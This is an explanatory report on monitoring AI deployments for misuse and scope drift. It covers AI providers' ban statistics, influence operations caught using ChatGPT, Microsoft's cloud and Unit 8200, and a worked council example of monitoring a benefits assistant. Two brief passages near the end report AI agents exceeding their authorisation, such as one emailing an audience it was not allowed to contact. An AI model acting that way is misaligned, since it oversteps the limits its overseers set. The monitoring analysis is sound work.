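Many cities have now decided whether and how police may use the cameras, which their police had been deciding search by search. A campaign group counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). DeFlock The USA's *Surveillance Daily* (2026), a campaigners' news digest, reports that Columbus will let its contract expire on 25 December and that Santa Fe County has limited how its agencies may use the technology.

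Flock told staff on 2 December that it would lay off about 28 per cent of them, or more than 350 people. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) adds that the company plans to put more resources into preventing abuse of its plate readers and will soon launch its first product for this.

The deadline for compulsory audits and case codes is the end of December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they work. The number of officers caught may well rise in 2027 even if misuse does not. If the audit software goes from about a third of agencies to all of them and finds misuse at the same rate everywhere, it will detect about three times as many cases.

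## What can usage-policy enforcement data say about misuse?

AI companies' counts of misuse have the same weakness as Flock's, because they depend on how hard a company looks as well as on what its users do. In its half-yearly figures, Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Misuse of Claude may well have grown, but several other changes could have produced much of the increase.

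### From detection to appeal

A provider's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. Enforcing it usually takes four steps:

1. Detection: software scans for signs of a breach. To find images of child sexual abuse, for example, Anthropic compares uploads with the digital fingerprints of known images, a method called hash matching. It also runs a classifier, a model that tries to recognise images nobody has catalogued yet.
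2. Review: staff or software decide whether the flagged use broke a rule.
3. Penalty: the provider warns the user, suspends the account or closes it.
4. Appeal: a banned user can ask for another review, and the provider may overturn the ban.

These steps enforce the provider's rules, which are usually looser than the deployer's. For example, the fraud team's unapproved use of the council's assistant probably didn't break the provider's rules. Ban figures are therefore of little use for studying drift, and they don't include misuse that breaks only a deployer's own rules.

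### Why did bans rise eightfold?

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned bans per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

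Bans fell by more than a third in early 2025, then doubled, then rose eightfold. A rough formula separates the possible causes:

bans ≈ accounts × share that break a rule × share of those that Anthropic bans

Bans would rise eightfold if all three factors doubled, or if Anthropic had eight times as many accounts and nothing else changed.

*Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue therefore grew 14-fold, while bans rose between 16- and 17-fold over the same year. Bans per million dollars of revenue went from about 600 to 700, a much less alarming change than the rise in total bans. But revenue is a poor substitute for a count of accounts. Free users bring in no revenue, and a company that triples its spending may not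 open any new accounts. If most of the growth came from large businesses, the number of accounts rose far less than 14-fold, and a larger share of them were banned.

Better detection could explain part of the rise. Anthropic's child-safety figures, which also rose steeply, give some idea of how much a new detection method can add. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic relied on hash matching and reported 613 pieces of content to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. It then added classifiers, and in the first half of 2026 it made 15,079 reports. Hash matching produced 12,614 of these, while the classifier for new images produced 2,018, or 13 per cent. Hash matching alone therefore led to about 20 times as many reports as there had been pieces of content a year earlier, although the two units are not quite the same. More users, more scanning or a longer list of known images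 could all have contributed. Anthropic split these reports by method, which shows that the new classifier was not the main cause of the increase, but it does not split its bans this way.

Some of the 11.4 million accounts probably belonged to the same people. A spammer who opens a new account after each ban would add 181 bans between January and June if Anthropic took a day to ban each account, but only about 26 if it took a week. Faster enforcement can therefore raise the number of bans even if the number of offenders stays the same.

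Anthropic has also widened its description of what it counts. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans as a penalty for breaking its Usage Policy. For the second half, Anthropic (2026) added its terms of service and its policy on supported regions (the countries where it offers Claude). A ban for getting around a regional block, even just to proofread a letter, could now count the same as a ban for fraud. But the new wording came before the eightfold jump, so it can't by itself explain the jump. Anthropic may have enforced the regional rules more strictly in 2026, or banned people it would previously have warned.

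Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing a few more figures for each period.

| Missing figure | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Active accounts | Whether Anthropic banned a larger share of accounts or just had more of them |
| Bans by reason | How many bans were for harmful use, and how many for using Claude in the wrong country |
| Distinct people or organisations banned | How much of the total comes from replacement accounts |
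| Bans by method of detection | Whether new software found violations that Anthropic used to miss |
| Warnings and suspensions | Whether Anthropic switched from milder penalties to bans |
| Violations in a random sample of all accounts | How common misuse is, including misuse that routine detection misses |

The random sample would be the most useful. Suppose Anthropic checked 10,000 randomly chosen accounts every six months, using the same rules and method each time, and found violations in 200 in one period and 210 in the next. A jump in bans between those periods would mostly reflect growth in the number of accounts or changes in enforcement. The check would intrude on the privacy of users who had done nothing suspicious, so Anthropic would have to limit what its reviewers could see.

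Under the EU's Digital Services Act, Anthropic also publishes reports on enforcement and complaints for some features of Claude.ai. The report listed on its website in July 2026 covers May to December 2025, before the jump.

### Overturned bans

Anthropic overturned about 11 bans for every 100 appeals in the first half of 2026, up from three or four in earlier periods. At the previous period's rate, the 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 overturned bans, 29,000 fewer than the actual number. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to give people another chance. A single faulty detection rule could also have banned enough people at once to account for the whole difference.

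The 11 per cent covers only the bans that people appealed, about one in 29, so it doesn't show what share of all bans were wrong. People who know they broke a rule may not bother to appeal, and some who did nothing wrong may sign up with a competitor instead. The figure also isn't a false-positive rate, which would be the share of rule-abiding accounts that Anthropic banned by mistake. Nobody can calculate that rate without knowing how many rule-abiding accounts there were.

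If the overturned bans were Anthropic's only mistakes, it wrongly banned 42,000 accounts, or 0.4 per cent of all those it banned. The number rises to 1.2 million if it was wrong as often about people who never appealed as about those who did. Anthropic could narrow this range by having fresh reviewers check a random sample of bans, including bans that nobody appealed.

### Rule-breakers' share of revenue

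Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing contains a rarer kind of figure, a share of a known total. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that customers who broke the company's rules accounted for 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If the share was the same in the first half of the year, those customers paid between $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion in those six months.

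Fried adds that some outside experts believe much of this came from distillation, in which someone sends a model enormous numbers of requests and trains another model on the answers. A handful of customers doing this could pay Anthropic more than millions of spammers on free accounts, so the number of bans could fall while rule-breakers' share of revenue rises, or the reverse. Neither figure measures harm, since a person planning a violent crime might need only one cheap conversation.

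The revenue estimate also depends on how much misuse Anthropic has found. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company expanded its detection in August and September. The company warned investors that the estimate might change as it uncovered more, and that banned customers might return through replacement accounts. The ban count for the second half of 2026 will include the months after detection expanded, so another rise would be just as hard to interpret.

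### What case studies add

A case study can explain what a banned user was trying to do. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned and thought probably came from China.

People using the first group of accounts posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips about a grid operator's auction prices. These then appeared on X beside links to genuine news stories. They also had ChatGPT edit their work reports, which explained how to build convincing Facebook identities and keep backup accounts, and so in effect gave OpenAI a description of their methods.

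The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its users asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI also linked the group to accounts on X that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

A half-yearly total of bans would count each of these accounts once, but OpenAI's description also covers who probably ran them, what they wanted and how far they got. Neither campaign attracted much genuine attention. The case studies also show why such misuse is hard to detect from single requests. Some requests were for ordinary office work, such as extracting usernames or formatting data for a spreadsheet, and OpenAI could recognise their purpose only by connecting them with other requests and with posts on X.

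OpenAI can describe only the misuse it has caught, and it chooses which cases to publish, so two campaigns from China in one report are not evidence that most misuse comes from China or that propaganda is more common than fraud. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in these two campaigns, since it depends on data centres and one campaign appeared to target its reputation. The report doesn't give the number of accounts in either group or the total number of other influence campaigns OpenAI banned in the same period.

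Even a complete set of OpenAI's cases would leave out a lot of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that the people behind such operations may use different AI models at different stages. The June report adds that China's covert online operations favour Chinese models running on the operators' own computers. No provider receives those users' requests, so none can ban them.

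### An Israeli military unit on Microsoft's cloud

Companies find it harder to police large customers whose files they have promised not to read. Microsoft's Azure rents out storage, computing power and AI tools, and its customers include Israel's Ministry of Defense.

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian*, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit that intercepts communications, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit had previously stored calls from tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*. The unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 to ask for help moving intelligence onto Azure. Microsoft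 gave the unit a separate area of its cloud, and the collection grew to cover millions of people's calls. Microsoft says nobody told Nadella what kind of data the unit planned to store.

Storing a whole population's calls instead of only those of listed suspects greatly expands the scope of surveillance, and the unit appears to have chosen to do so deliberately. If the reports are right, this was still misuse, because Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance, as do the terms at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

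Part of this story had been public for six months. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, the AP had obtained internal Microsoft data on the military's storage and its heavy use of AI translation, and had also reported that the military used Azure to compile information from mass surveillance.

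Microsoft responded in May with what Fortune described as apparently its first public acknowledgement of how deeply it was involved in the war. After interviewing dozens of employees, examining documents and hiring an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds.

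After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for another review. Microsoft's president told employees on 25 September what the firm had found so far (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The reviewers had looked at Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the ministry's own files. They had found evidence that supported parts of *The Guardian*'s account, including records of the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith did not say which unit had lost access, but *The Guardian*'s sources identified it as Unit 8200, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

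### Why did journalists find it first?

Smith explained that the reporters had sources outside Microsoft who knew things the company could not find out without breaking its privacy promises to customers. This is a fair explanation of why Microsoft did not know what was in the recordings, but it doesn't fully explain why the first review found nothing. The Associated Press had based its February report partly on Microsoft's own data, and the evidence that persuaded Microsoft in September came from the company's own business records. Presumably the first reviewers could have examined many of the same records.

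The later reviewers had a more specific claim to check, which named the unit, the kind of data and the region where it was supposedly stored. The earlier review had dealt with a general question about harm in Gaza. Microsoft said that the August report contained "additional and precise allegations". Knowing that the recordings were supposedly in the Netherlands, for example, would tell a reviewer which billing records to check.

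Microsoft also had less incentive than the reporters to keep looking, since proof of a breach would oblige it to act against a paying customer. Some of its staff must have known about the project, because they had helped set up the unit's separate area, but it is less clear whether they knew what the unit would store there.

### Could rising consumption have shown it?

Consumption measures volume, and an army at war is likely to use more of almost everything. The Decoder reports that leaked Microsoft documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. That much storage would hold about 400 million hours of calls at 64 kilobits per second, a standard rate for phone audio. It would also hold a year of continuous video from 146 cameras at 20 megabits per second, and the storage bill would look the same.

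Several records together would have been more informative than the total. Microsoft's customer was a unit that intercepts communications. It had a storage area built specially for it, its use rose steeply, and it did a great deal of machine translation. Those facts were enough to justify asking what the unit was storing, but Microsoft could not tell from this metadata whether the calls belonged to 50,000 suspects or five million other people. To find out, it had to read the content, hear from someone who knew, or ask the customer.

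When consumption soared in late 2023, Microsoft could have asked the ministry to explain in writing how its use complied with the terms, without opening any files. It made a similar request before its final report, when it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied. The ministry might have refused to answer, but even a misleading reply would have given Microsoft a stated purpose to compare with later evidence.

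### After the services were disabled

An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the decision would do "no damage" to the military's operational capabilities. Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft employee who campaigns against its Israeli contracts, called it an unprecedented win but pointed out that most of the contract remained. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

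Microsoft's June 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. If it did, Microsoft's records would show the misuse ending even though the surveillance continued elsewhere.

Outsiders have kept asking Microsoft for more detail. In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal for the company to assess how well its human-rights checks work, as The National (2026) reports. In May 2026, the EFF, Amnesty International and three other groups asked Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings. Soon afterwards, news reports said the company had fired the head of its Israeli business.

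According to the June summary, which is a few pages long, Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promises better checks before it signs national-security contracts, closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries, and more guidance for staff. It also plans periodic reviews of how its policies apply when a project's scope changes. Such a review might have caught Unit 8200's expansion of surveillance from suspects to a whole population, if someone had told the reviewers about it.

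Employees who work with a customer are often the most likely to notice such a change. Microsoft now lets them report concerns anonymously through an internal portal, and promises to keep reports confidential and not to retaliate. Some staff may still hesitate, because Microsoft fired several colleagues after protests over its work for the Israeli military.

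## How can several indicators be combined into a diagnosis?

Microsoft could have learned more by combining several business records than by looking at the storage total alone, and the council can do the same with the records of its housing-benefit assistant. The example below follows the assistant through its twelve-month approval, from March 2026 to February 2027. All the figures are invented.

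### A year of requests

Staff make 10,000 requests in March and 40,000 in February. Software sorts each request by task.

| Task | Status in the scope statement | March | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies | Approved | 9,000 (90%) | 24,000 (60%) |
| Summarising case files | Approved | 800 (8%) | 9,200 (23%) |
| Recommending payment decisions | Excluded | 0 (0%) | 6,000 (15%) |
| Other | Not mentioned | 200 (2%) | 800 (2%) |

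The fourfold rise in the total is growth in volume, and a rent increase that brought in more claims could explain it. The change in the mix of tasks is more informative. One way to measure it is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

distance = ½ × (|60 − 90| + |23 − 8| + |15 − 0| + |2 − 2|) = 30 percentage points, or 0.30

The distance runs from 0, when the two mixes are identical, to 1, when they have no category in common. A distance of 0.30 means that 30 per cent of March's requests would have to move to another category to match February's mix. The distance is convenient for a dashboard because it is a single number however many categories there are.

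But the distance does not depend on which categories grew. If drafting had fallen to 60 per cent and summarising had risen to 38 per cent, the distance would also be 0.30, even though the council had approved both tasks. A monitor should therefore also track the share of requests outside the approved tasks, which actually rose from 2 to 17 per cent.

Changes within a category don't affect the distance either, so it would miss recommendations written into summaries. But it can rise by chance in small teams. A team that makes only 50 requests a month would typically be about 0.04 away from March's mix even if its habits matched that mix.

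As with the quarterly alarm, the monitor misses slow change if it compares each month only with the one before. If the mix shifted evenly over the year, neighbouring months would differ by only about 0.03.

### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, can catch slow growth before any single month looks alarming. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for quality control. It keeps a running total of how far a figure exceeds its baseline:

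new total = old total + this month's share − baseline − slack

If the result is below zero, the monitor sets it to zero. The slack is a small allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose the council uses the share outside the approved tasks, with March's 2 per cent as a fixed baseline and one percentage point of slack. The monitor then adds each month's excess over 3 per cent to the total and raises the alarm when the total passes five points.

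| Month | Share outside approved tasks | Rise since last month | Share minus 3% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2% | – | −1 | 0 |
| April | 2% | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| May | 3% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| June | 4% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| July | 5% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| August | 6% | 1 | 3 | 6 (alarm) |
| September | 7% | 1 | 4 | 10 |

After September the share grows by two points a month until it reaches 17 per cent in February. A simple alarm for any month more than five points above March would go off in October, two months after the CUSUM.

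The CUSUM has a bigger advantage when growth levels off. If the share rose to 5 per cent and stayed there, it would never be more than three points above March, so the simple alarm would never go off. The CUSUM would add two points a month and go off in the third month. A single month at 6 per cent would add three points to the CUSUM, which would come off over the next three months if the share went back to 2 per cent.

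*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to monitor medical AI, describes such methods as well suited to detecting gradual change. There are no established settings for monitoring scope, though. Lowering the threshold catches real changes sooner but produces more false alarms. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) used one point of slack, as the council does, to track how unequally AI models treated different groups, but set the alert threshold at ten points. At that threshold, the council's alarm would go off in October. The paper simulated the changes it detected, so its settings are only a starting point. The council could try several thresholds on its own first few months of data.

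A CUSUM alarm also doesn't show what caused the change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using the method where an AI "judge" scores a medical system's output. Clinicians would check a random sample of cases, and the chart would track how often they disagreed with the judge. A rise in disagreement could come from a change in the judge, the medical system or the mix of patients. The paper also cites work that retrospectively applied a related test to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them. Such a test can show that a doctor's patients are dying more often than expected, but finding out why requires an investigation.

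### Which team changed?

Suppose the monitor splits February's requests by team. The original housing-benefit team made 26,000 of them, and the fraud team, which had no access in March, made 14,000.

| February requests | Original team | Fraud team |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies | 22,900 (88%) | 1,100 (8%) |
| Summarising case files | 2,320 (9%) | 6,880 (49%) |
| Recommending payment decisions | 260 (1%) | 5,740 (41%) |
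| Other | 520 (2%) | 280 (2%) |
| Distance from March's mix | 0.02 | 0.82 |

The original team uses the assistant for nearly the same mix of work as it did in March. Almost all the overall change comes from the new team, which made 96 per cent of the recommendation requests. A manager who hadn't separated the figures by team might have retrained 40 benefits officers whose use of the assistant had barely changed.

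The monitor should still check how the original team's 260 recommendation requests are spread across officers. If each officer made six or seven, some may not know the difference between summarising and recommending, and clearer examples could help. If one officer made 250, the monitor should talk to that officer.

The original team's 40 officers also went from 250 requests each in March to 650 in February, so they may have started to skim the replies. A seeded-error test could show whether they have.

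The split shows that the change happened in the fraud team, but not why. The head of benefits may have added the team after a successful trial, an IT administrator may have created the accounts because someone asked, or fraud officers may have ignored a ban. The February log could look the same in all three cases.

### What the council's files add

Under the scope statement, only the head of benefits can widen the assistant's use, in writing and after a test. The monitor therefore looks for an approval, dated before the fraud team's first login in May, that names the team and covers recommendations. If the council had such an approval, supported by a test of recommendations, the change would count as earned trust.

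In this example there is none, so the diagnosis is drift. The monitor finds an April email in which the fraud team's manager asked the IT department for accounts "to speed up reviews", and a ticket showing that an administrator created them in May. Nobody had sent the fraud team the scope statement.

Reading the assistant's output would not have revealed this, because the fraud team's summaries could all be accurate. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI agent emailed people about investment returns. Every email was well written and gave correct figures, so a compliance officer checking them one by one would have found nothing wrong. But the agent had written to a different audience from the one it was authorised to contact, which was visible only in the sequence of queries behind the emails.

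Suppose instead that the fraud team's manager had accepted the scope statement as a condition of getting the accounts. The same 5,740 requests would be misuse, because they would break a usage policy that applied to the team. An officer can break a rule without knowing it, so the monitor should also find out who knew about the policy, since that affects whether the council needs to train people or discipline them.

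*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) covers AI agents that exceed their instructions while trying to do a good job. Reviewers using its scheme label each breach as an incompatible purpose, more data than the task needs, an action the instructions explicitly forbid, or a risky action taken without the required confirmation. The council could apply the same labels to its staff's requests. The paper classes all four as drift, but ignoring an explicit ban is misuse if the ban applied to the user.

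Concealment is stronger evidence that people knew about a rule. Suppose the council had reminded staff of the ban in October, and the next month the fraud team's logged recommendations had fallen by 1,500 while its summaries rose by about the same number. The officers might have relabelled their requests, or the supplier might have updated the labelling software that month. The monitor couldn't tell which from the labels, as with the police search logs, and would have to read a sample of the new "summaries". Even the content may not show what someone intended. Rao and colleagues list users' intentions among the things that usage monitoring still reveals poorly.

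In the example, fraud officers chose "payment recommendation" from the menu every time, which suggests that they saw no reason to hide it.

The council could have made this inquiry easier by planning its logs differently. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for companies preparing for the AI Act, asks whether logs are detailed enough to reconstruct whether a decision fell within the intended use. It gives the example of a company using a tool meant for screening engineers to screen executives, and asks whether the company logs use outside the approved scope as misuse. A neutral label such as "outside scope" would be better, because the software can't detect whether someone approved the use last week.

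### Does the new use work?

The approval record doesn't show whether the recommendations are correct. Suppose auditors take a random sample of 300 recommendations and work out the right decision from each case file before looking at the assistant's answer. They find that 24 recommendations, or 8 per cent, are wrong. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 12 per cent, which means roughly 330 to 700 wrong recommendations a month.

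The auditors need to compare the assistant's 8 per cent error rate with that of fraud officers working without it. If the officers decide 12 per cent of cases wrongly, the assistant's recommendations might be an improvement, but if they get only 3 per cent wrong, the assistant is making things worse unless officers catch most of its mistakes. The kind of error matters too, because a wrongly suspended payment can cause a family to lose its home, while a wrongly continued one mostly costs the council money.

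The auditors should also check the payment records to see what officers did with the 24 wrong recommendations. If officers rejected 20 of them, the review step is catching most of the errors. If they followed 20, the council has probably been making hundreds of wrong decisions a month.

A good result would not turn the past year into earned trust, but it would be a reason to consider approving the use now.

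### Why most alerts can be false

So far the monitor has been looking for a change across thousands of requests, but individual misuse is much rarer. Suppose the council forbids staff to look up friends, relatives and neighbours, and 200 of February's 40,000 requests (0.5 per cent) break this rule. The council buys a detector that flags 90 per cent of prohibited requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others.

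The detector flags 180 of the 200 prohibited requests. It also flags 2 per cent of the 39,800 permitted ones, which is 796, so only 18 per cent of the 976 alerts are real. Spending ten minutes on each alert would take one person about 163 hours, roughly a month of full-time work.

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Permitted requests outnumber prohibited ones by 199 to one, so a detector that wrongly flags a small share of them produces more false alerts than correct ones, even if it catches most prohibited requests. Catching more of the prohibited requests hardly improves this ratio.

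| February's alerts | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 180 | 796 | 18% |
| The detector catches all prohibited requests | 200 | 796 | 20% |
| It wrongly flags 1% instead of 2% | 180 | 398 | 31% |
| 5% of requests are prohibited instead of 0.5% | 1,800 | 760 | 70% |
| The council checks only files outside the officer's caseload | 144 | 157 | 48% |

The last row assumes that 8,000 of the requests concern files outside the officer's own caseload, including 160 of the 200 prohibited ones. Checking only those 8,000 would cut alerts by more than two-thirds but miss 36 more prohibited requests. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends a similar approach for scam calls, limiting checks to high-stakes moments such as a large bank transfer.

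Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a small network that produced a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intruders. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught all 20 could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless entry in 100,000. Axelsson thought that a security officer would soon learn to ignore a detector whose alarms were mostly false.

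The council's hypothetical detector is realistic. Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) tested a commercial service that scans messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. On English text, it flagged 88.6 per cent of harmful messages and 1.3 per cent of harmless ones. If it were equally accurate on the council's requests, about a quarter of its alerts would be correct.

The detector might do better or worse in real use, because a company commissioned the test and all the messages were synthetic. Many of the harmless test messages closely resembled harmful ones, so the detector might wrongly flag fewer ordinary requests. But it caught only 19 of 28 harmful messages written by an AI model that had produced little of the test set, which suggests it could miss more harmful messages in real use. Tuzhykov advises organisations to measure false alarms on their own messages.

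Ignoring the alerts would make the detector useless, but punishing someone over a single alert would be unfair. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma and proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals. The council could treat an alert as a reason to compare the request with the officer's caseload, and take no action against anyone until a person has made that comparison. It should also avoid ranking officers by their number of alerts, because an officer who makes 650 permitted requests in a month would still trigger about 13.

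### Weighing the indicators together

Some of these figures repeat the same evidence, so combining them all into a single score would count that evidence more than once. The distance, the share outside the approved tasks and the CUSUM all come from the same task labels. If a software update mislabelled 4,000 summaries as recommendations, all three would rise. Agreement between indicators is stronger evidence when they come from separate records, such as a log, an IT ticket and an audit of case files.

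A score could also let one good figure hide a missing one, such as when excellent accuracy hides the lack of a decision or a signed approval hides the lack of a test. The table therefore keeps the indicators separate. The last column rates the evidence behind each row as good, fair or thin.

| Indicator | If trust is earned | If it is drift | If it is misuse | Innocent cause of a misleading reading | Evidence |
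|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total requests | Rises or stays flat | Rises or stays flat | Rises or stays flat | More claims after a rent increase | Good: passport searches and cloud storage both show how little totals reveal |
| Share outside originally approved tasks | Rises after a decision | Rises without one | Rises, or falls if users relabel requests | New labelling software | Fair: real police logs reveal new uses, but the labels are unreliable |
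| Use by a new team | Starts after approval | Starts before approval | Starts despite a ban | A reorganisation that renames a team | Fair: a few documented cases |
| Override rate and seeded errors | Overrides fall, and reviewers still catch planted errors | Overrides fall, and reviewers catch fewer | No clear pattern | Officers stop rewording correct drafts | Good: several experiments, though none with benefits officers |
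| Approval record | Earlier than the first use | Missing or late | May forbid the use | Someone filed the approval elsewhere | Fair: detailed permits, but from the heavily regulated field of driverless taxis |
| Audit of the new task | Passed beforehand | Missing or late | May be good or bad | A sample full of easy cases | Fair: sound statistics, few published audits of a new use |
| Reaction to a reminder of the rules | Users point to the approval | Users stop or ask for approval | Use continues under another label | A new menu changes the labels | Thin: suggestive examples from police logs |
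| Alerts from a misuse detector | Few, mostly false | Few, mostly false | More, but many still false | Permitted requests that resemble misuse | Good on the arithmetic, thin on detectors in offices |

Most indicators can distinguish only some of the explanations. The approval record comes closest to distinguishing earned trust from drift, while the reaction to a reminder is more useful for telling drift from misuse. The total number of requests is often the easiest figure to obtain, but it doesn't distinguish any of the explanations.

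A deployment can also have more than one diagnosis. In February, the original team's drafts are approved work, the fraud team's summaries and recommendations are drift, and the 200 look-ups of friends and relatives are misuse. If the council gave the whole deployment one diagnosis, it would punish too many people or too few.

### Matching the response to the diagnosis

Participants in the NIST workshops said the plan for responding to an anomaly found by monitoring was often unclear, and Rao and colleagues list as an open question who can act on a finding. The council should settle both before monitoring finds an anomaly. Otherwise, the people who already depend on the new use will be arguing about the rules and the result at the same time.

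| Finding in February | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The original team makes more requests for approved tasks | Approve: renew the scope if officers still catch enough seeded errors | Head of benefits |
| The fraud team summarises case files without approval | Test first: let a few officers continue, using housing-benefit files only, while auditors check the results | Head of benefits, with advice from the data-protection officer |
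| Both teams ask for payment recommendations, and 8 per cent are wrong | Restrict: switch off recommendations until the council has compared them with officers' own decisions | The IT manager can switch them off at once; only the head of benefits, with legal advice, can restore them |
| A reviewer confirms that an officer looked up a relative | Stop: suspend the officer's access and investigate | A senior manager outside the officer's own team |

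Narrowing the assistant's use should be easier than widening it. Officers lose some time if the IT manager switches off recommendations by mistake. But if the IT manager could also restore them, one person could again widen the scope, as an administrator did in May by answering an email. Legal advice matters here because of the AI Act's high-risk rules.

The fraud team's manager should have a say in these decisions because they know how much time the summaries save. But they should not decide alone, because they would have to find that time elsewhere if the council withdrew the summaries. The auditors should come from outside both teams for the same reason.

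Switching off an AI tool can also cause harm. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that disabling an AI judge may remove a safeguard if the judge blocks unsafe output or directs urgent cases to a clinician. It recommends matching the review to the risk and checking the fallback in advance. The fraud team made 14,000 requests in February, and if its officers no longer have time to read full case files, an abrupt ban could leave them with a backlog or tempt them to use a chatbot on their phones. The council could switch off recommendations at once, because of the stakes, and reduce the summaries over several weeks.

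None of these responses corrects past decisions. The council should find the claimants whose payments it stopped or cut after a recommendation, and have an officer decide each case again from the file. It can use the log to find them if each entry records which case the recommendation was about.

If the head of benefits approves the fraud team's summaries, the council should also give the monitor a new baseline for judging later changes, and keep the original one from March.

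### When an indicator becomes a target

People change their behaviour when managers reward a number. Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in May that Amazon employees were running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of AI use. According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, the company withdrew the ranking because the extra use was raising its cloud costs. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI."

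Amazon revised its guidance for software engineers in October to say that using more AI doesn't necessarily mean doing better work, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*. *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the guidance treats usage figures as useful signals that may add cost or complexity when managers turn them into targets.

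Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control people. Participants in the NIST workshops named it as a major challenge for monitoring. They also named the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. Because wrongly stopped payments are hard to trace, a busy monitor may end up watching only the council's task labels, which are easy to count.

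Officers can game each of the council's indicators in a different way. If managers reward a low share of requests outside the approved tasks, officers can label recommendations as summaries. If managers require officers to change at least 5 per cent of drafts, officers can swap "Dear Sir" for "Dear Mr Khan" and leave a wrong deadline in place. A target for high use could lead to pointless requests like those Amazon saw, which would also make misuse look rarer as a share of the total.

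The council can reduce gaming by keeping these figures out of appraisals and team rankings. It can also audit the labels. If auditors read 200 randomly chosen requests labelled as summaries in February and find payment advice in 20 of the answers, about 920 of that month's 9,200 summaries were probably also recommendations. If that proportion rises after managers start rewarding a low share of recommendations, officers may have changed how they label their work rather than the work itself.
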